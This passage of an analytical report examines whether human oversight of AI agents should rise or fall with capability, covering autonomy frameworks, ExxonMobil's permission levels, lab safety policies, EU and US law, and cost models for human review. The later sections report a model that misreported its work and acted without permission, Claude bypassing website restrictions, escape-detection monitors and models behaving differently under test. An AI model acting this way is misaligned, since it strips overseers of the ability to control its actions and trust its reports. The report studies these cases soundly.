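The task force nevertheless wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy. It found that they were underusing proven functions, including automatic take-off and landing, and automatic return to base after losing communications. It blamed poor design, weak coordination of research, hurried deployment and operators' lack of trust. This is a documented deployment overhang in organisations that had strong military reasons to use whatever worked.

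In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues distinguish *self-sufficiency*, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from *self-directedness*, its freedom from outside control. This distinction resembles the one SAE International draws between ability and authority.

NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A mistake would have been very costly, so a large team of engineers directed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues give this as an example of *under-reliance*. The opposite error, *over-trust*, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. Since organisations make both errors, capability does not determine how much freedom a machine gets.

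But Bradshaw and colleagues want designers to raise self-sufficiency and self-directedness together, rather than hold machines back for good. They add that a machine high on both is hard to work with if people cannot see what it is doing or predict what it will do next. Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich argued in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2018 that people and machines must interact in more sophisticated ways as machines become more capable.

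Shneiderman rejects one part of this tradition, the idea that computers should be teammates. He regards them as devices for which people remain responsible.

### Capability and permission at ExxonMobil

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues describe how their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil, decides how much autonomy to give AI agents. They use one scale, C1 to C5, for what an agent can do and another, A1 to A5, for what the company allows it to do.

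| Level | What the agent is able to do (C) | What the company allows (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or reason simply when called | Perform one limited task each time a person starts it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete a task that a person has defined | Carry out a series of steps under supervision |
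| 4 | Turn a goal into an open-ended series of steps and complete them | Pursue a goal within set limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Run an entire operation, monitoring it and adapting | Make decisions under policies that people authorised beforehand |

Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets a ceiling on its permission level, so a C3 agent can have A3 at most. They then choose a level at or below the ceiling by considering the possible damage, whether people could reverse it, who would be accountable, and what safeguards exist. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to run at A1 to A3.

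Their main case is a system that looks after a large store of company data, including live readings from drilling sensors. An employee can ask it to "find and fix data gaps". A supervising agent passes the request to a second agent, which finds the gaps, then to a third, which reads the records of past data jobs to work out what went wrong. A fourth starts a *backfill*, a job that fills in the missing data. Each specialised agent is at C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because it turns a goal into several tasks and coordinates them.

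ExxonMobil runs this system at A3, although it is capable enough for A4. A faulty backfill could corrupt data that depends on it, or lower data quality without anyone noticing. A human supervisor therefore monitors the results, approves consequential actions, and can intervene or reverse them. The system also keeps a permanent record of what it does and limits how often an agent can repeat a step.

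Zheng and colleagues consider A3 safe enough because people can check the results against the original data, each agent's chain of reasoning is only three or four steps long, and repairs can be undone. The company could also drop to A2 without reassessing the system's capability. At A2, the system would recommend repairs and people would carry them out. The company is unwilling to accept A4 for such important data, however capable the agent is.

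A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 written reports a year from oil and gas fields. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3, but it runs at A2 and gives only advice. Engineers cannot check its answers as easily, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

In both deployed systems, an institution deliberately gave an agent less autonomy than it judged the agent could handle. These cases count against the claim that capability necessarily determines autonomy. They are much weaker evidence that the restraint worked, because the account includes no error rates, no record of how often supervisors refused an action, and no comparison of the data system's performance at A3 and A4.

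The two cases also fit a general tendency for autonomy to rise with capability. Both systems run one level below their ceiling, so the more capable one has more autonomy. If a company always stayed one level below, a C5 agent would get A4, and oversight would fall as agents improved even though the company restrained every one of them. Two systems are too few to establish such a rule, and Zheng and colleagues explain each decision by its particular risks.

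### How far capability limits the choice

The ceiling makes permission depend partly on capability, which is a form of the technical version of the coupling claim. The ceiling does not hold for every machine. An airbag has at most the abilities of a C1 system, so the ceiling would let it act only when a person starts it, but it inflates by itself. Zheng and colleagues note that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which fits poorly with a fixed ceiling for each level. The rule is more plausible for agents with broad tasks, where nobody can engineer the surroundings to make up for the machine's limits.

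Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, take a similar position on artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental tasks. They grade a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. The grade depends on what the system could do, not on whether it is deployed, because legal, social and ethical obstacles may keep a capable system out of use. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, and argue that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but that a lower level may still suit a particular task better.

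Feng and colleagues think that earlier frameworks of this kind tie powerful capabilities too closely to the higher levels of autonomy. A stronger model can also be a better Level 1 assistant, because it gives better suggestions and summaries while the user still makes the decisions.

Even if greater capability only makes higher levels of autonomy possible, without requiring them, it still creates some upward pressure on autonomy. Suppose a company picks whichever available level it values most. When a better model makes a higher level available, the company either stays where it is or moves up. It has no reason to move down unless something else changes, such as the new model being capable of more serious damage or the company giving it riskier work.

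Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe a different limit in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, writing that an agent can reach higher levels of autonomy only through "a reduction in the frequency and strength of external direction or oversight". This follows almost directly from their definition of autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, so it does not conflict with Shneiderman's framework, whose automation axis measures how much the machine does, not how much direction it receives.

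The statement means that designers cannot give an agent full independence and also direct its every step. It does not determine how much independence a more capable agent will receive. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat an agent's power to affect its surroundings, which they call *efficacy*, as a separate dimension, so a designer can leave an agent free to act but confine it to a simulation. They also suggest that agents acting independently may need more rigorous safety verification and monitoring. If so, people would give fewer instructions during the work and do more checking before and after it.

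The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also depends on capability. Testers first run an agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all the main tasks, they place it at Level 5. If it doesn't, they repeat the tasks with progressively more help, and its level depends on the least help it needs to succeed.

Suppose the required success rate is 80%. An agent scores 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% when it can also consult its user, so it is at Level 3. Its developers then install a better model and change nothing else, and the agent scores 82% alone. It is now at Level 5, although nobody has decided to give it more autonomy. The test does detect deliberate restrictions, because an agent that its developers had programmed to wait for approval would still fail the round in which it works alone. But the test gives the same result for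 an agent that stops because its designers require it to and one that stops because it cannot continue, even though a better model would change the result only for the second.

### From one designer to a market

Competition can make it impractical for any developer to keep a person involved, even though each may be free to do so. In a simple example, two companies sell similar agents, and each decides whether its agent must ask for approval before consequential actions. The figures are invented and give one company's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

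| The company's choice | Rival keeps approvals | Rival drops approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps approvals | 10 | 4 |
| Drops approvals | 14 | 7 |
| Drops approvals and expects to pay 5 in damages | 9 | 2 |

Without liability for damages, the company earns more by dropping approvals, whether its rival keeps them (14 instead of 10) or drops them (7 instead of 4). The rival faces the same figures, so both drop approvals and earn 7 each, although both would have earned 10 by keeping them. If dropping approvals carries an expected bill of 5 for damages, each company earns more by keeping them, whatever the other does.

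The result depends on the companies doing worse when both drop approvals, perhaps because accidents put customers off. If the approvals caught few errors and mostly wasted time, both companies might profit from dropping them, and there would be no dilemma. Customers may also pay more for an agent that asks for approval first.

NASA and ExxonMobil used their machines for their own work and would have borne much of the loss from a failure. NASA would have lost a rover, and ExxonMobil would have damaged its own data. A company that sells agents to others may bear less of the loss, and its customers may complain more about interruptions than about rare errors. It may also let customers decide how much autonomy the agents have. At Feng and colleagues' Level 4, users can specify which actions need approval, so the developer sets the options and each customer chooses among them.

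Military competition removed people more slowly than one might expect from rivals, since the Defense Science Board found proven autonomous functions going unused. But its task force treated this as a problem to solve. It also urged intelligence agencies to track adversaries' use of autonomy so that the United States would not be surprised. A rival's progress could therefore become a reason to loosen human control, even where the armed forces had been slow to do so.

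Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate*, which could help preserve the choice. It would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit organisation, with evidence that it behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

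Voluntary certificates would help customers who want more oversight find it, but they would remove the competitive pressure only if a regulator, an insurer or enough large customers required them. ExxonMobil's procedure is binding within the company, because an application that fails the review does not go into use.

Even with a binding limit on autonomy, companies could increase the amount of work each person supervises. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", which Bradshaw and colleagues cite, holds that people use any improvement in a system to make it work harder and faster. A company could keep its agents at Level 4 and give each approver ten times as many requests. Feng and colleagues already worry that approvers will lose interest and accept whatever the agent proposes, and they leave open how designers could prevent this.

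## Whether oversight should rise or fall with capability

Designers who can choose how much autonomy to give a capable system must decide whether people should oversee it more or less as it improves. Some argue for closer oversight because a more capable system can do more damage. Others argue for less because, once a system does a task better than people can, human interference causes deaths or makes the work worse.

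People in this debate sometimes mean different things by oversight. Before a model's release, its developer or a regulator can test it, restrict who gets it or prevent its release. Once the model is in use, people can approve, watch or review what it does. A company might test a model for months and then let it run unattended, or release it untested to customers who approve each step it takes.

### The argument from risk

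*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as they hand over more control to an agent. It defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". It ranks systems on five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote; at the third, it picks tools and decides how to use them; and at the fourth, it decides whether to carry on with another step. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

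Mitchell and colleagues then consider what happens to values such as accuracy, consistency and efficiency as the level rises. Language models sometimes produce false statements that look correct. If a model can choose tools, the same weakness may lead it to use the wrong one, and in an agent that takes many steps, one error can cause the next. For other values, a higher level brings benefits as well as risks. An agent that needs less guidance is more helpful to its user, but it may also replace an employee or encourage misplaced trust. Security is a particular worry because an outsider who hijacks an agent can make it send out confidential information, which the outsider can then use to find more victims.

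Mitchell and colleagues conclude that agents which leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks. Their evidence comes from earlier research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, so it shows how autonomy could cause harm but not how often it does. Their autonomy scale also doesn't consider whether a user must approve each action. A coding agent that writes and runs new code fits the description of the top level, where they list the system as in control, even if its user has to approve every command.

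Their argument concerns autonomy more than capability. To conclude that better systems need more oversight, one must also assume that their failures would do more damage. This is plausible where an ability is dangerous in itself, such as finding security flaws in software, or where people give a better system more important work. Suppose a new model cuts an agent's error rate from 2% to 0.2%, and its owner then gives it work in which each error does 100 times as much damage. The expected damage per action rises tenfold. If the work stayed the same, the expected damage would fall to a tenth of its previous level, and the owner would have a reason to check less.

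### Safeguards at capability thresholds

The leading AI laboratories have written rules that add safeguards as models become more capable. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" capability if it could create new ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High-capability model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even for models it does not plan to release. A dangerous model could do harm before release if staff used it carelessly or someone stole it.

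A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which relates the company's practices to new laws in California and the European Union, still describes the earlier framework as the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that likewise adds duties at capability thresholds. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) practised for a threshold that Anthropic's models had not yet reached by assessing the risk that its deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. They judged the risk very low but not negligible, and published reviews of their report by an internal team and by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.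 A later Anthropic risk report considers a model that uses its extensive access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds, called "critical capability levels".

Under these policies, scrutiny of a model should increase with its capability. But the safeguards may be automatic filters or better protection against theft, and neither requires a person to check more of what the model does in use. A developer could add filters that stop a model from answering dangerous questions about biology, and its customers could still let the model write software without approving each action. The companies also set the capability thresholds, judge whether a model has reached them, and can revise them.

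### The argument from performance

The case for leaving a better system alone is much older than language models. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians with simple statistical formulas at tasks such as diagnosing patients. The formulas generally did as well or better. Clinicians who could see a formula's answer and overrule it tended to do worse than the formula alone, because they made too many exceptions.

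People are sometimes justified in overruling a formula. In an example Meehl used in 1954, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Dawes and colleagues accepted such exceptions, but objected that clinicians thought they had found one far more often than they really had.

Many of these formulas did little more than add up a few test scores. Their advantage over clinicians on one narrow task was enough to support the argument for not overriding them, however limited they were otherwise. Equally, a model's general capability is no reason for people to reduce their oversight on a task they still do better than the model.

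A rule that kept people driving after machines had become safer would lead to avoidable deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, found a similar effect from delaying the introduction of driverless cars. It compared allowing them onto the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The earlier introduction saved more lives in most scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. The study compared dates of introduction, not amounts of supervision.

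Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a broader version of the argument. In a February interview quoted in the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), he spoke of wanting to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. According to Mills, Amodei and others think it would be irrational, and perhaps morally wrong, for people to keep control once AI had proved better than they are at curing diseases or preventing disasters. They point to self-driving cars as the model.

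The comparison with cars works best for tasks that a system repeats many times with countable results. Regulators can compare crashes over millions of similar journeys, but they can't run a country's economy thousands of times to see whether an AI system manages it better than people do. A good record is also weaker evidence about a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test, which is one of Christiano's worries.

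### The dispute of November 2026

Mills reported on 25 November 2026 that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Executives at rival companies had already begun attacking this idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

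Amodei responded the same day. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, published by Newsweek, that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a particular task from start to finish. Axios stood by its report.

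Amodei's position on particular tasks is close to the argument from performance. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that giving AI more agency in driving, designing cancer drugs and writing software was "clearly desirable in many cases" and would save many lives. But he also thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, including AI developing more powerful AI with too little human supervision. Mills notes that Amodei had earlier said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people made worse decisions.

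Williams (2026) disputes the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. He argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

Some people in the AI industry predict a handover without recommending it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, spoke in October of a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take over the running of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome "is inevitable", not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who did not prefer that a benevolent AI rule humanity, but could see no other option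 once superintelligence existed. Believing that oversight will fall can weaken people's efforts to keep it, even when they want it to continue.

In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wanted developers to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". The limits on superintelligence would be "evolving", so how much they restrained anyone would depend on who could change them and on what grounds.

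Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task explains why someone might let AI drive but not write laws. Voters have a claim to choose their laws even if a machine would choose better ones, while few passengers feel entitled to decide when their car changes lanes. Many decisions fall between the two. An AI system that decided every application for disability benefits would be completing a task from start to finish, but applicants would also see it as governing them.

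### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for recruitment, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and controlling borders. Article 14 requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

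- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

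Article 14 of the EU AI Act bases the amount of oversight on the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, and does not mention how capable the system is compared with others. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while a far more capable chatbot that helps people plan holidays is not.

The Act requires oversight of risky uses, and its separate rules for general-purpose models increase scrutiny of the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a rough indicator of capability. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

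Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to cover most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force in July and postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

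Since 2018, Article 22 of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A typical case is a program that refuses an online loan application without any person looking at it. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents or if another law authorises them. When relying on a contract or consent, organisations must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

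Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization might try to avoid it by having a clerk approve whatever the program recommends. European data protection authorities have advised that a token review is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score, as the German agency SCHUFA does for lenders, is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to sign a contract. Having a person at the bank therefore did not necessarily take the process outside Article 22.

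A company's duty under Article 22 of the GDPR stays the same however accurate or capable its program is, and it protects people affected by correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

### Can required oversight do harm?

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, objects that rules of this kind can make matters worse. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, based on experiments in which people often failed to correct an algorithm's mistakes.

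On his account, the policies fail, and they also give governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that they could not otherwise justify. Suppose a welfare office wants a program that recommends cutting people's benefits. The public might reject the program if it acted alone, but accept it because an official signs off on every case. If the official has three minutes for each case and no way to check the program's reasoning, the signature adds little protection, but the official can be blamed when a cut is wrong.

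Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

One reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists others, including coping when a system breaks down, giving reasons for a decision, and respecting the dignity of the person it affects. An official who corrects few mistakes may still be useful if applicants can explain unusual situations to them, but only if the official has time to listen. The paper also criticises laws that put a person in the loop without making clear what the person is for.

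Others reply that bad oversight arrangements do not prove that good ones are impossible. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues write in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs enough power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, control over their own behaviour, and intentions that suit the role. Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that institutions should assume human overseers may be incompetent or biased, and check them too.

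Article 14 answers part of Green's objection by requiring systems to help their overseers understand them and avoid relying on them too much. It does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors. An agency could measure this by planting known errors among real cases and publishing the share its reviewers caught, which would provide the kind of evidence Green wants.

His objection may become more serious as systems improve, because errors become rarer and those that remain may be harder for a person to recognise. If so, a rule that someone must approve every decision would keep the review rate at 100% while reviewers caught a smaller share of the errors.

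### Proposals in the United States

American lawmakers have focused on oversight before release. As of 4 December 2026, they had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

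| Proposal | Who would test the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Government safety standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

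The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company deploys a model internally and before it releases one. A company's own use of a model can be risky, especially in AI research, and a rule that applied only at release would not cover that use.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. They support the draft but think it is too slow, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The oversight requirement would be open to Green's objection unless the centre defined "meaningful"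 by results.

### Tighter controls on two companies' models

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, describes the model as better than the company's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to continue a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*.

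Both faults would have weakened oversight in use. A user cannot refuse a step that the agent never asks about, and a later review helps little if the agent gives a false account of its work. By holding the model back, OpenAI used oversight before release to make up for control its customers would have lacked afterwards. The decision applied to one model and did not stop the company from releasing more capable ones. Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

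Anthropic tightened its controls in October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, including submitting forms and working around restrictions. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, a step that required no extra reviewers.

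Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another control, a program that checks in real time for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. People hear only about the actions this automated reviewer flags.

Both cases are evidence against the claim that more capable systems necessarily get less oversight. They are weaker evidence that oversight rises with capability, because misbehaviour prompted each decision and a better-behaved model of equal ability might have faced no new restrictions. Anthropic's decision also limits oversight before release. A model tested without the live web cannot harm real websites during the test, but testers learn less about how it will behave when a customer gives it a browser.

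## When a human check is worth its cost

People who disagree about oversight often assume different values for the same four quantities. A human check on an AI system's action pays for itself when

p × d × L > c.

- *p* is the chance that the action contains an error.
- *d* is the reviewer's catch rate (*c* in the earlier formula for errors that get through).
- *L* is the loss if the error gets through.
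- *c* is the cost of the check, including the reviewer's time and the cost of any delay.

The left side is the average loss the check prevents. The table uses invented figures for an agent whose actions a person can review for $10 each.

| Situation | p | d | L | Loss prevented per check | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 5% | 60% | $1,000 | $30 | Yes |
| Better system, same tasks | 1% | 60% | $1,000 | $6 | No |
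| Better system, larger tasks | 1% | 60% | $10,000 | $60 | Yes |
| Larger tasks, and errors that are harder to spot | 1% | 10% | $10,000 | $10 | It only breaks even |

If the error rate falls to 1% and nothing else changes, the owner should drop the check, in line with the argument from performance. If the owner then gives the agent tasks with ten times as much at stake, the check becomes worthwhile again, in line with the argument from risk. Capability lowers *p* but can also change the other three quantities, so the inequality does not determine whether a better system should get more oversight or less.

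An agent can be unsafe to leave alone even when a human check saves no more than it costs. If an action puts $10,000 at stake and has a 1% chance of error, the expected loss is $100. A reviewer who catches a tenth of the errors reduces that loss by only $10, so a review that costs $10 breaks even and still leaves an expected loss of $90. The owner then needs a better way to check, or a reason to think the action is worth the remaining risk.

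Better systems can lower *d* by producing work that is harder to judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its output, and need to supervise it while it works. The cost *c* can also rise, because longer outputs take longer to read and because the delay from a human check takes up a larger share of the total time as the agent speeds up (Amdahl's law).

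Review already takes a lot of time for some professional work. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, counts the model's time, an expert's time to review the result and, if the result isn't good enough, the time to redo the task by hand. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates from *GDPval*'s figures that review alone limits GPT-5 to a 3.6-fold speed-up, which means that reviewing the work takes more than a quarter of the time needed to do it by hand.

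### Good actions that a reviewer blocks

Reviewers also stop actions that were fine. If *f* is the share of sound actions that a reviewer wrongly blocks and *G* is the loss from blocking one, the net value of a check is

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × G − c.

Suppose the reviewer blocks 2% of sound actions and each false alarm costs $200. That adds an average of about $4 to the cost of each check, so the check that only broke even now loses money. False alarms also matter more as a system improves. If 1% of a system's actions are faulty, a reviewer who catches 60% of those will block, on average, 0.6 faulty actions and about two sound ones in every 100.

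*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses this kind of calculation to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The method needs the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the probability of a failure.

For example, suppose an automated reviewer catches 40% of errors, blocks 1% of sound actions and costs 10 cents a check. With an error rate of 1% and $1,000 at stake, it gains about $2 per action, while the human reviewer loses about $8. With $10,000 at stake, the human reviewer gains $46 and the automated reviewer $38. The human reviewer catches more errors but is worth the higher cost only when enough money is at stake.

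### Checking some actions and not others

If every item is alike and the error rate is known and steady, the cheapest policy is to check everything or nothing. The statistician W. Edwards Deming derived this rule for factories, where an inspector can test each part before it is used. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) recounts his example of a television maker that tested every circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Of every 100,000 circuits, 15 were defective, and repairing a television cost $30, so each test prevented less than half a cent of repairs. In another of Deming's examples, a department store made mistakes in one transaction in 1,000, but each mistake cost $500 to correct. A 25-cent check prevented 50 cents of losses on average, so the cheapest policy was to check every transaction.

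Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything. In several of the factory cases that Emmanuel Papadakis analysed in 1985, manufacturers still had not reached that point after a long time and had to keep inspecting everything indefinitely.

Selective review is valuable because errors in some of an agent's actions cost more than errors in others. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day with an error rate of 1%. An error in one of its 100 irreversible actions, such as sending a payment, costs $10,000. An error in any of the other 900 costs $100, because someone can undo the action. The reviewer again catches 60% of errors, and each check costs $10.

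| Policy | Cost of checks per day | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $10,900 | $10,900 |
| Check everything | $10,000 | $4,360 | $14,360 |
| Check only irreversible actions | $1,000 | $4,900 | $5,900 |

The cheapest policy reviews only 10% of actions, yet it prevents more than 90% of the loss that checking every action would prevent. Averaged over all actions, a $10 check prevents only $6.54 of losses, so an owner who looked only at the average might wrongly drop review altogether.

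Random sampling also helps by showing when the error rate has changed. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 identical actions a day, each with $1,000 at stake. Its error rate is 1% for 80 days, then a faulty update raises it to 5% for the next 20. Checking nothing costs $1.8 million over the 100 days, and checking everything costs $1.72 million. If the owner checks 100 random actions a day, notices the change within two days and then checks everything, the total is about $1.47 million.

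Industrial inspectors have long adjusted their checks to a supplier's record. Brown and Rutemiller, in *A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection Under Military Standard 105D*, describe a US military standard that thousands of factories used. Buyers could take smaller samples after accepting ten batches in a row with few defects, and had to apply a stricter pass mark after rejecting two of the last five batches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly holds that people cannot approve every action an AI agent takes in a long task, and should match their checks to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Deployers could then relax the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

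Selective review also reduces reviewer fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judged the first 25 actions perfectly and then became less reliable with each further one. When the reviewer had to judge all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When a program sent the reviewer only the 64% of actions it scored as riskiest, 42% got through. Both figures are high because Turan chose difficult cases that the program scored poorly. Turan also assumed the pattern of fatigue, so the simulation shows how extra checks could make a system less safe, but not how often they do.

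Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A plausible reason is that some systems' errors are easier to identify in advance.

AI can help pick out the cases most worth checking. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated two ways of reviewing applications for SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. Caseworkers and applicants made most of the errors, but the agencies face the same shortage of reviewers as organisations that oversee AI. One method used a statistical model to rank cases by risk, so reviewers still had to search each case for mistakes. The other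 used an AI system to point reviewers to specific discrepancies, such as a wage that did not match the payslip.

Chohlas-Wood assumed that searching one part of a case took ten minutes and succeeded half the time, while checking an AI flag took five minutes and corrected a real error 80% of the time. Under these assumptions, risk ranking alone cost about seven times as much as risk ranking combined with AI flags. Here AI raises *d* and lowers *c*, so more human checks are worthwhile. But the flags cannot reveal income that an applicant never reported.

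The timing of checks also matters in a long task. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) assumed that an agent drifts further from what its user wants the longer it works alone, and that later reviews take more effort because there is more to read. They calculated that the schedule which minimises errors plus review effort has more frequent checks near the start, and found support for this in experiments on writing literature reviews and building websites. But their calculation lets the agent revise earlier work after each check, so an agent that ends its task by publishing a website or deleting a database may still need a check just before that step.

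### How long a reviewer should look

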